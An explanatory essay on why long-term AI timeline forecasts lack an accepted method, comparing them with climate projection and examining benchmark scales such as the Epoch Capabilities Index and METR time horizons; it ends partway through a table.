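# Long-term AI forecasting: why no method is accepted, and why experts' timelines differ by decades

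## What a long-term AI forecast says, and what an accepted method would need

Long-term AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed people at most or all of the work they do. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies make these forecasts, and governments and investors consider them when planning. Some forecasters simply state the date they expect, while others calculate one, for instance from the growth of computing power. No method is generally accepted, and the predicted dates differ by decades. Part of the difference arises because people use similar names for different events, but much of it remains when they mean the same event.

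### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold. It works best as a set of probabilities by year rather than a single date. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that had produced many of the studies he relied on.

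His figures are cumulative, so the 50% for 2060 includes the 10% for 2036. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the chance for each period, if we treat "more than 10%" as exactly 10%.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2036 | 10% | 10% |
| 2037–2060 | 40% | 50% |
| 2061–2100 | 17% | 67% |
| After 2100, or never | 33% | – |

The median date, here 2060, is the year by which the cumulative chance of transformative AI reaches 50%. The chance of arrival in 2060 itself is less than 2% if the 40% for 2037 to 2060 is spread evenly over those 24 years, though the median is easily mistaken for a prediction of arrival in that year. The forecast also gives a one-in-ten chance of arrival by 2036 and a one-in-three chance of no arrival this century. If 2060 passed without transformative AI, that would not prove the forecast wrong. Half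 the probability falls after 2060, and a third of that half falls in the years up to 2100, so someone who had learned nothing else in the meantime would give the next forty years a one-in-three chance.

Two people can share a median date and still disagree. A forecaster who gave 5% by 2050, 50% by 2060 and 95% by 2070 would be very surprised by an arrival in 2040, but Karnofsky would not. The early end of a timeline may matter more to a planner than its middle. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports what is, to their knowledge, the largest survey of AI researchers. Its best-known result is a median date of 2047, but the same combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the researchers answered.

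### The events that people forecast

That median of 2047 is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which by the survey's definition exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". If people still do even one task better or more cheaply, HLMI has not arrived. Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist before anyone had lost a job to it.

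Another group of respondents in the same survey answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when this holds for every occupation. As with HLMI, such machines only have to be possible to build, not in use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, instead describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording excludes. Since occupations consist of tasks, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time. The median date for FAOL was nonetheless 2116, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the two forecasts differ.

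Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common and loosest term. It usually means AI about as able as people across most cognitive work, but each forecaster must decide what "able" and "most" mean. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, uses a definition with four conditions that include robotic abilities, and in February 2026 its forecasters' median date was 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds that definition both too strict and too lax. The robotic condition could delay the date because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. Yet an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

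Even a precisely defined term can mean different things in different studies. Müller and Bostrom also asked about HLMI in an earlier survey, but defined it as machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Most" is a lower bar than "every", and matching a typical worker is easier than beating all workers on both quality and price. Anyone who compares the two surveys' dates to see how opinion has changed is therefore comparing forecasts of different events. Transformative AI is different again because it is defined by its effect on the world, so a system could qualify by transforming the economy without being general.

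### Stated and calculated forecasts

Grace and colleagues distinguish judgment-based forecasts from model-based ones. In a judgment-based forecast, such as their own survey or the Metaculus forecast, people state their probabilities directly, based on whatever they know and however they weigh it. A model-based forecast calculates the date from explicit assumptions. The best-known example, Biological Anchors, starts from an estimate of the computation a human brain performs, calculates what it would cost to train an AI of comparable size, and projects when somebody will be able to afford it.

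One advantage of a model is that critics can see which assumption to dispute, but models don't necessarily agree with each other more than people do. Grace and colleagues list median dates of 2052 for Biological Anchors, 2064 for an approach based on emulating a whole brain, later than 2100 for two other models, and later than 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Someone has to choose a model's inputs, and for a quantity like the brain's computing power that choice is largely a judgment. People who state their own probabilities have often read the models, too. Karnofsky considered Biological Anchors, which implied about an 80% chance by 2100, and a calculation based on the length and scale of past AI research, which implied 20%. His own estimate of two-thirds lies between them, and he gives no formula for deriving it from those figures.

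### A question without a field

Grace and colleagues write that judgments about the future of AI, including those in their own work, are difficult and that there are "no established methods" of making them well. They recommend combining several kinds of noisy evidence, including extrapolated trends, comparisons with similar past events, economic models and the forecasts of various groups, but they give no rule for how much weight each should get.

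Karnofsky attributed the difficulty to a lack of dedicated experts. His topics, he wrote, "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them", and no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will come. The studies he drew on required knowledge of AI, neuroscience, animal behavior, economic history and the philosophy of probability, and hardly anyone knows all of these subjects. He thought it a mistake to leave the question to AI researchers alone, because forecasting is a different activity from building things. He compared this to asking solar-energy developers or oil companies to forecast climate change, when they have only some of the relevant knowledge. He was also unsure that the question suits a university department, since predicting AI's arrival seemed to him closer to predicting who will win an election than to political science.

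Karnofsky considered and rejected the skeptical view that it is sensible to wait for a mature field with a consensus, like climate science. If greenhouse emissions had begun to rise only recently and no climate science existed, he argued, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before acting. This is a good argument for paying attention without a consensus, but not for trusting a particular date.

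Several organizations have since taken up parts of the work. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on hundreds of AI models. It is now a nonprofit that keeps databases of chips, data centers and the computation used in training, runs its own tests of new AI systems, and models AI's effect on the economy. METR, also a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. In describing its mission, METR says AI will "probably" be able to do most of what humans can do "at some point", but gives no date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brings together panels of experts and skilled forecasters and works on ways to reward people for honest forecasts about the distant future.

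The AI Futures Project goes furthest toward publishing dates. According to its *About Us* page, the nonprofit's first major release was AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In December 2025 it published its *AI Futures Model*, which calculates when AI will pass milestones such as the full automation of coding. The model put that milestone about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The November 2026 update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. People who follow the evidence should revise their forecasts often, but swings this large within a year also suggest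 that no single date deserves much confidence.

These groups have supplied data and regular forecasts that did not exist when Karnofsky wrote. There are still few of them, and their members overlap. METR's staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors for Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who work independently.

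### Four tests of an accepted method

An accepted method would first need an agreed quantity to forecast. Two weather services that predict tomorrow's rainfall mean the same thing by a millimeter of rain, and anyone can check the gauge the next day. AI forecasters would need to agree on a threshold and on how to tell when it has been passed. Without one, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may seem to disagree when both could be right.

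The method also needs a causal model, or a stable regularity, that links known causes to that quantity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give asteroid impacts as a case where this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to its frequency. They extend this relation to larger impacts and estimate the energy at which the damage would become a global catastrophe, which gives a defensible probability for an event no human has seen. Calculations that equate the computation an AGI needs with that of a human brain have a similar form, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider their assumptions far more tenuous because AI progress does not depend on physics alone.

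An accepted method would also need a record of scored forecasts that looked about as far ahead as the one in dispute. A single outcome is weak evidence for or against a probabilistic forecast. Karnofsky's timeline, for example, gave a fair chance to arrival around both 2030 and 2090, so neither would prove it wrong. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they rate at 20% occur. Such a record exists for superforecasters, generalists who have done very well in forecasting tournaments, but mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.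 The election record wouldn't persuade anyone to believe this.

Their essay concerns the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and one of its arguments does not apply to timelines. They calculate that it could take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect that someone habitually rates very rare events at 1%. Timeline forecasts mostly involve larger probabilities, where far fewer forecasts are needed to detect errors. The obstacle for timelines is that nobody can score a forecast for 2060 until then, unless the event happens first.

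Finally, independent groups have to reproduce the results and challenge them. Another team should be able to rebuild a model from its published description and get the same answer, and rival teams should build models on other assumptions. Competing groups and national agencies have done this in weather forecasting and macroeconomics for decades. Outside experts reviewed several of the studies behind Karnofsky's timeline, but reviewing a model does not involve rebuilding it. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential AI forecasting models.

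A method can make up for weakness on some of these tests. Asteroid forecasters can rely on physics even though they have no record of predicted catastrophes, and car insurers can rely on data about past accidents even though they have little theory of why a particular driver crashes. But nothing makes up for the lack of an agreed quantity, because forecasts can't be scored without one. Without independent groups, an error in a model can go unnoticed for years. A method that fails every test might still produce the right date, but nobody could know that beforehand.

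AI has already passed some thresholds, at least one of them years earlier than researchers expected. In the 2022 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but according to 80,000 Hours, it could do so by 2024 at the latest. METR has removed finding new cybersecurity exploits from its list of future AI capabilities because AI can now do it.

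## How climate projection works, and which of its parts AI forecasting has

Climate scientists also make projections decades ahead that depend on what people will do, and governments accept their method. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face the adversarial scrutiny that climate models receive. Whether AI forecasting could become a similar science depends on which parts of a climate projection have a counterpart in AI.

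### From emissions to warming

A climate projection starts with an emissions scenario, an assumed path for the carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases that people will release. The scenario is based on assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy.

The next step is to work out how much of the CO2 stays in the air. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), an assessment for the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that burning fossil fuels had released about 78 billion tons of carbon since 1958, and that the atmosphere had gained about 42 billion tons, which raised the CO2 concentration by 20 parts per million (ppm). At that rate, emitting another 10 billion tons would add a little over 2 ppm if half of it stayed in the air. The share that stays was uncertain because clearing forests had also released a poorly known amount of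 carbon.

The added CO2 absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. Doubling its concentration traps about 4 more watts per square meter, averaged over the globe. This change in the energy balance is called radiative forcing. Charney and colleagues had relatively high confidence that the figure was correct to within 25%, because laboratory measurements and satellite observations supported the methods used to calculate it.

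Finally, the trapped energy warms the planet. A warmer Earth emits more heat, so it warms until outgoing energy again matches incoming energy. Warming also sets off feedbacks, which are changes that strengthen or weaken it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds have long been the largest source of uncertainty because they change in many ways and on scales too small for global models to represent, according to Allan, Arias and colleagues in *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their text is part of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

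Scientists summarize this last step in one number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity. It is the long-term warming from a doubling of CO2, with feedbacks included. If we call it S, the simplest form of the calculation is:

warming = S × log2(C/C0)

C is the CO2 concentration and C0 is the preindustrial level, which was 280 ppm according to the climate website Skeptical Science. The formula uses a logarithm to count doublings because each doubling traps about the same amount of extra energy. At 420 ppm, roughly the level of the early 2020s, C/C0 is 1.5, which is 0.585 of a doubling. If S is 3°C, the warming is 3 × 0.585, or about 1.8°C. At 560 ppm, CO2 has doubled and the warming is 3°C. The first 140 ppm therefore adds about 1.8°C, and the next 140 ppm adds only about 1.2°C.

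| CO2 concentration | Doublings since 280 ppm | Warming if S = 2°C | Warming if S = 3°C | Warming if S = 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 ppm | 0.585 | 1.2°C | 1.8°C | 2.9°C |
| 560 ppm | 1 | 2°C | 3°C | 5°C |

These figures are for the eventual warming from CO2 alone. Allan and colleagues put the actual warming since 1850 at about 1.1°C. The oceans are still responding to past increases in CO2, and particles from air pollution have canceled part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Full climate models don't use the formula. They simulate the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans in three dimensions, and S is one of the results.

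### What a projection leaves open

The formula gives the warming at 560 ppm but not the year the concentration will reach that level, which depends mostly on what people do. Charney and colleagues estimated that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later with 2% growth, and well into the twenty-second century with constant use. The physics is the same in all three cases, so the spread of more than seventy years comes from the assumed fuel use.

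The group did not consider itself competent to project the workings of human society, so instead of choosing among these futures, it asked what the climate would do if CO2 rose on a known schedule. Climate scientists still work this way. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) describes projections as predictions "conditional upon a specific forcing scenario". The IPCC's Sixth Assessment uses a core set of five scenarios, which Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes as spanning a wide range of plausible futures. Warming by 2100 stays below 1.5°C in the lowest scenario and exceeds 4°C in the highest.

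A projection of 4°C of warming under high emissions therefore applies only if emissions are high. If governments cut emissions and the warming stops at 2°C, the projection hasn't failed. Testing it requires separating errors in the physics from errors in the emissions scenario.

### How past projections did

Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later measurements. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. These periods lasted from 16 to 40 years, about as far ahead as many AI timelines extend.

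They first compared projected and observed temperatures directly. Ten of the 17 projections matched, meaning the difference between projection and observation could have been zero, given the uncertainty in both. Four others had too much warming and three had too little.

To allow for scenarios that turned out wrong, they then divided each projection's warming by its increase in forcing and compared this ratio with the real world's. They did not rerun the old models with actual emissions. A model that projected 0.6°C of warming for 1 extra watt per square meter, for example, implies about 2.2°C for a doubling of CO2, which they assumed adds 3.7 watts per square meter. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

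The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues. They published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Much of the error came from assuming too much growth in methane and in halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The projected warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations, so the physics was more accurate than the emissions assumptions.

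This record is good but not perfect. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 by both measures, so allowing for wrong scenarios raised the number of matches but not the average skill. Part of that rise probably comes from uncertainty about past forcing, which makes it easier to count a projection as a match. The 17 projections were also not independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model.

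Some early projections were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, which made them project too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out greenhouse gases other than CO2, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors roughly canceled. Comparing projected and observed temperatures alone would not have revealed this. An AI forecaster who names the right year could also have made errors that happened to cancel.

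### An accepted method with a wide range

Even with this record, scientists have narrowed the range for S only slowly. In 1979 Charney and colleagues estimated S at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. According to Skeptical Science, they based the range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C largely on the first two global climate models, one of which gave 2°C and the other 4°C. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment gave the same range in 2013, with a 66% chance that S lay within it. The Sixth Assessment had the same best estimate as Charney, 3°C, but narrowed the 66% range to 2.5–4°C and put the 90% range at 2–5°C.

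Four decades of research with much better computers left the central estimate where it was and halved the width of the range. Governments accepted the method anyway. Scientists agreed on how to calculate warming and on which answers the evidence excluded. None of the models that Charney and colleagues reviewed gave negligible warming, and the group looked for an overlooked effect that could cancel the warming and found none. AI timeline models agree less than this, with median dates centuries apart.

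The Sixth Assessment narrowed the range by combining several kinds of evidence, which Allan and colleagues list as the feedbacks, the warming since industrialization, ancient climates such as the last ice age, and statistical links between models and observations. The newest climate models had a higher average S than the previous generation, and some fell outside the 90% range. The IPCC could check these models against evidence from outside them, so it did not simply adopt their average. Some of the models, for instance, produced simulations of ancient climates that contradicted what is known about those periods. AI forecasters can't check their models this way, because there has been only one history of AI and it is short.

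### Where climate scientists ask experts

Climate science has no model that its own experts trust for some questions, such as how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will shrink. Scientists don't understand some of the processes well, and satellites have observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* that this record is too short to separate a lasting trend from natural variation. They therefore asked 22 specialists for their judgment.

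Their procedure was stricter than an ordinary survey. Each expert first answered 16 test questions from the field, for which the organizers already knew the answers. For each quantity, the expert gave a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. The organizers scored how well these probabilities fitted the true answers and how narrow the ranges were. Experts who fell below a set level of accuracy, however eminent, got no weight in the final result.

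Only eight of the 22 experts received any weight. Bamber and colleagues report that the accuracy scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, so people with similar knowledge of ice differed widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. The organizers had also removed two experts' answers because those experts had misread the definitions or the baseline.

The combined forecast was of how much melting and sliding ice would add to sea level by 2100. For 2°C of warming, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the median was 51 cm, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 7 and 178 cm, a factor of about 25 apart. For 2200, the 95th percentile at 5°C was 7.5 meters.

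The range had also widened since an earlier exercise in 2012, although scientists had improved their models and gathered more observations. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning" and write that it is not uncommon. As people learn how complex a problem is, they may see more ways it could turn out. So more research does not always bring experts' forecasts closer together, even in a science with good instruments and well-tested physics.

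The IPCC shows such expert judgments alongside the model projections of sea level, but labels them as based on processes in which it has low confidence. It calls the spread among the projections "deep uncertainty", which arises because scientists disagree about the right conceptual model of an ice sheet.

Tipping points are even harder to project. A tipping point is a threshold at which gradual pressure sets off a strong feedback, and the system shifts abruptly and often irreversibly. According to many models, such shifts could happen, but the conditions for them are difficult to determine. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* states that nobody can concretely validate a model's prediction of a tipping point until the event happens. Statistical warning signs might help, but detecting them requires long, continuous measurements. The review *Tipping points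 and cascading transitions* notes that many climate records are too short or have gaps.

Scientists also want to know whether one tipping point could trigger another. Simplified models suggest that these interactions raise the overall risk, but the models take their inputs from what *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* calls "a dated expert elicitation", so their calculated results depend on judgment, as do those of many model-based AI forecasts.

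Tipping points are the closest parallel in climate science to capability thresholds. In both cases, something measurable rises gradually, and forecasters want to know at what level something qualitatively new and not yet observed will happen. The ice-sheet experts still had an easier task than AI forecasters. The organizers gave them the temperature, so they did not have to predict emissions or S. They answered in centimeters of sea level, and their field had enough known answers for 16 test questions.

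### The parts that AI forecasting has

AI forecasting has reasonable counterparts for the first steps of a climate projection but not for the last.

| Climate projection | Nearest counterpart in AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenario | Future spending on computing power | Close, though spending can change faster |
| CO2 concentration | Computation used to train a model | Close, since both are measurable |
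| Physics of trapped heat | Scaling laws for prediction error | Partial, since the laws are fitted curves |
| Warming in degrees | Arrival of a named ability | None, since no law leads to it |

Computing power resembles emissions because it drives the rest of the process, depends on human decisions and has a record of past growth. Sarma and colleagues count it among the inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal" for near-term action, since it follows from hardware economics and from investors' bets with their own money. The resemblance is weaker over decades. CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so past emissions fix much of the concentration for years ahead, whereas a company that loses its investors can stop training larger models within months.

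The counterpart to the physics is a set of scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its prediction error is low if it gave high probability to what actually came next. This error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power and data. In simplified form:

error = E + A/K^b

K is the computation used in training, and E is the part of the error that no amount of computation would remove. Researchers find A and b by fitting the curve to earlier training runs. If b is 0.05, each doubling of K removes about 3% of the remaining error above E, whether the model is small or large. As with CO2, the effect depends on the number of doublings. But physicists could test in a laboratory how CO2 absorbs heat, without relying on records of past warming. A scaling law summarizes past training runs, and extending it to a much larger model assumes that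 the same curve continues.

If the trend relating computing power to prediction error continues, a forecaster who knew exactly how much computing power developers would use each year could calculate the prediction error of the models of 2035. The forecaster still couldn't calculate whether those models will be able to run a company or design a new drug, because the error is an average over an enormous amount of text, most of which has little bearing on either ability.

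The average is a poor guide because steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 90% of the time. To predict when a model will be able to do the task, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the task has, how often the model detects its own mistakes, and how success on a step depends on prediction error. No general law supplies this information. Researchers can fit a curve to the scores on a particular test once several models have been tested, but the curve describes only that test, and there is no agreed scale of ability on which to place the result.

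Climate science had a similar gap in 1979. Charney and colleagues could estimate average global warming but could not predict regional changes with confidence, which mattered most for farming and other human concerns. They warned that inferring the regional changes from the average would be misleading. The global average was still worth forecasting for its own sake, because a rise in it is already a large change to the planet. By contrast, few people outside AI companies care about a model's prediction error except as a sign of what the model can do.

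The relation between computing power and ability can also change. A molecule of CO2 will absorb the same radiation in 2050 as it did in 1979, but a better training method can reach a given error with less computation, so A and b apply only to the training methods in use when they were estimated. Developers also make models more capable by training them further on particular tasks or letting them work longer on each problem, and the prediction error from the original training doesn't reflect these gains. A forecaster looking decades ahead would have to anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet.

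AI can also speed up its own development by helping with AI research. This could both increase the supply of computing power and improve training methods, which would change a forecast's input and the rule for turning that input into a prediction. The climate has feedbacks too, but scientists can measure several of them, and melting ice does not alter how CO2 absorbs heat.

AI forecasters could already make their forecasts conditional, as climate scientists do. A timeline such as Karnofsky's combines beliefs about how AI responds to investment with beliefs about how much people will invest. If the timeline turns out wrong, nobody can tell which beliefs were wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, mainly because the answers are more useful to decision-makers. Conditional forecasts could also be tested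 the way Hausfather and colleagues tested Hansen's 1988 projection.

### Whether AI forecasting is only young

A defender of AI forecasting could reply that climate modeling once looked just as unproven. Modelers published their first series of projected temperatures in the early 1970s, using simple equations. They had no record of successful projections, and scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Most of those projections still came close to the temperatures that followed. AI forecasters may also have had little evidence to use until recently. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that the field of AI dates from 1956, but that its models had come within range of the size of insect brains only in the previous decade or so.

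The comparison with climate modeling shows that a forecast can be good before anyone can prove it. It gives less reason to trust AI forecasts now, because people choose climate modeling as the example knowing that it succeeded. A field whose methods were never going to work would also have had no track record in its early years.

Early climate modelers also had more than AI forecasters have today. They agreed on what to predict, and the physics of heat absorption did not depend on their models. They mainly lacked faster computers, better measurements and several decades to compare projections with results, all of which could come with time. AI forecasters will also gain more scored predictions and more independent groups over time, perhaps quickly, since companies release new models every few months while a warming trend takes decades to stand out from natural variation.

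But a long record is useful only if what it measures stays the same. Hausfather and colleagues could learn about today's climate models from projections made in 1970 because the underlying physics had not changed. We may learn less about the 2040s from a record of AI forecasts made in the 2020s if AI systems work on different principles by then. Waiting also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a law that predicts abilities from computing power.

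Such a law would also need a unit for its result. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of S in 1896, and scientists can still compare it with the IPCC's because both are in degrees per doubling of CO2. AI forecasters have no unit of ability that would let them compare estimates made even a few decades apart.

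## Why there is no agreed scale of AI ability, and no agreed threshold on it

Most forecasts that use numerical measures of AI ability rely on test scores, an index that combines many tests, or the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Any of these can rank AI models, at least roughly. But to forecast when models will reach a threshold, we also need to know how far away it is, and that depends on what one step on the scale means.

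### Ranking and measuring

An ordinal scale only ranks things. The finishing order of a race, for example, shows who was faster but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero. Celsius puts its zero at the freezing point of water, so water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but equal steps stay equal. With an ordinal scale, any conversion that keeps the order is equally valid, even if it stretches one part of the scale and squeezes another.

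A claim that AI progress is slowing down, or a trend line extended to a future date, assumes that the steps on the scale of ability are equal. A ranking gives only the order, so it can't support either one.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, usually scored by the percentage of tasks a model completes. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 difficult math problems in its main set, so one percentage point means three more problems solved. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, explains why a percentage point is not a unit of mathematical ability. A new model could score 20 points higher, by solving 60 more problems, either because it is much better at math in general or because it has picked up one skill that 60 similar problems require.

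Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. Vaintrob notes that one of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to solve about 40% of a main set of math problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, while another solved about 60% and 5%. Which is better depends on how much weight the hard problems get.

Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores then level off even if the models are still improving. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, saturation tends to happen within one to three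 years, which leaves little data for forecasting decades ahead.

AI companies have a reason to train their models for well-known benchmarks, since buyers and investors compare the scores. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that material from widely used tests has leaked into training data. A model that has seen the questions can score higher without being more able. Some benchmarks instead understate ability at first. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam selected problems by testing them against the best models of the time, so the first scores were low by design.

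### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to follow progress for longer than any single benchmark can. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into one number for each model. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that scores follow this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and it is high when the tasks are all about equally hard. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

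Researchers observe only the scores, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps connect them. If one model has scores on an old benchmark and a newer one, and another has scores on the newer one and the newest, the benchmark they share links the oldest to the newest.

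The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, a change as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

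Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The steps are equal in that, on any given benchmark, each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. With α at 1, one unit on the original scale takes a model from even odds to 2.7 to 1, and the next takes it to 7.4 to 1. This equality follows from the choice of σ, and another S-shaped curve would space the models differently.

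### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a more familiar unit, time. It is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues first estimated it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds or less and involved things like picking out a certain type of file from four file names. The longest took people up to 30 hours.

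METR timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

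chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and the slope β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but the difficulty comes from how long people take on the task rather than from AI results.

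GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The measure ignores how long the AI takes, so this doesn't mean that o3 worked for 110 minutes. o3 also couldn't reliably do tasks of that length, since models' horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate.

The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model's horizon would be much shorter if METR measured task length by the maintainers' times.

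On a graph of log h, every doubling of the horizon is a step of the same size. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling is also an equal gain in ability. They analyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise with the time people need along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

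Time horizons also have a practical limit. METR last added a model, Claude Mythos, to its graph in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend the measure past tasks of about 30 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to use AI results to predict how long tasks take people, so that nobody has to time people on each new benchmark. This would work for longer tasks only if the relation between difficulty and human time stayed the same.

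### The same progress as a line and as an exponential

The best models form a nearly straight line when plotted on the ECI and a steep exponential curve when plotted by time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that connects the two:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They also found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. If we start from GPT-4 and apply that rate, the formula gives:

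| Years after GPT-4 | Capability C | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

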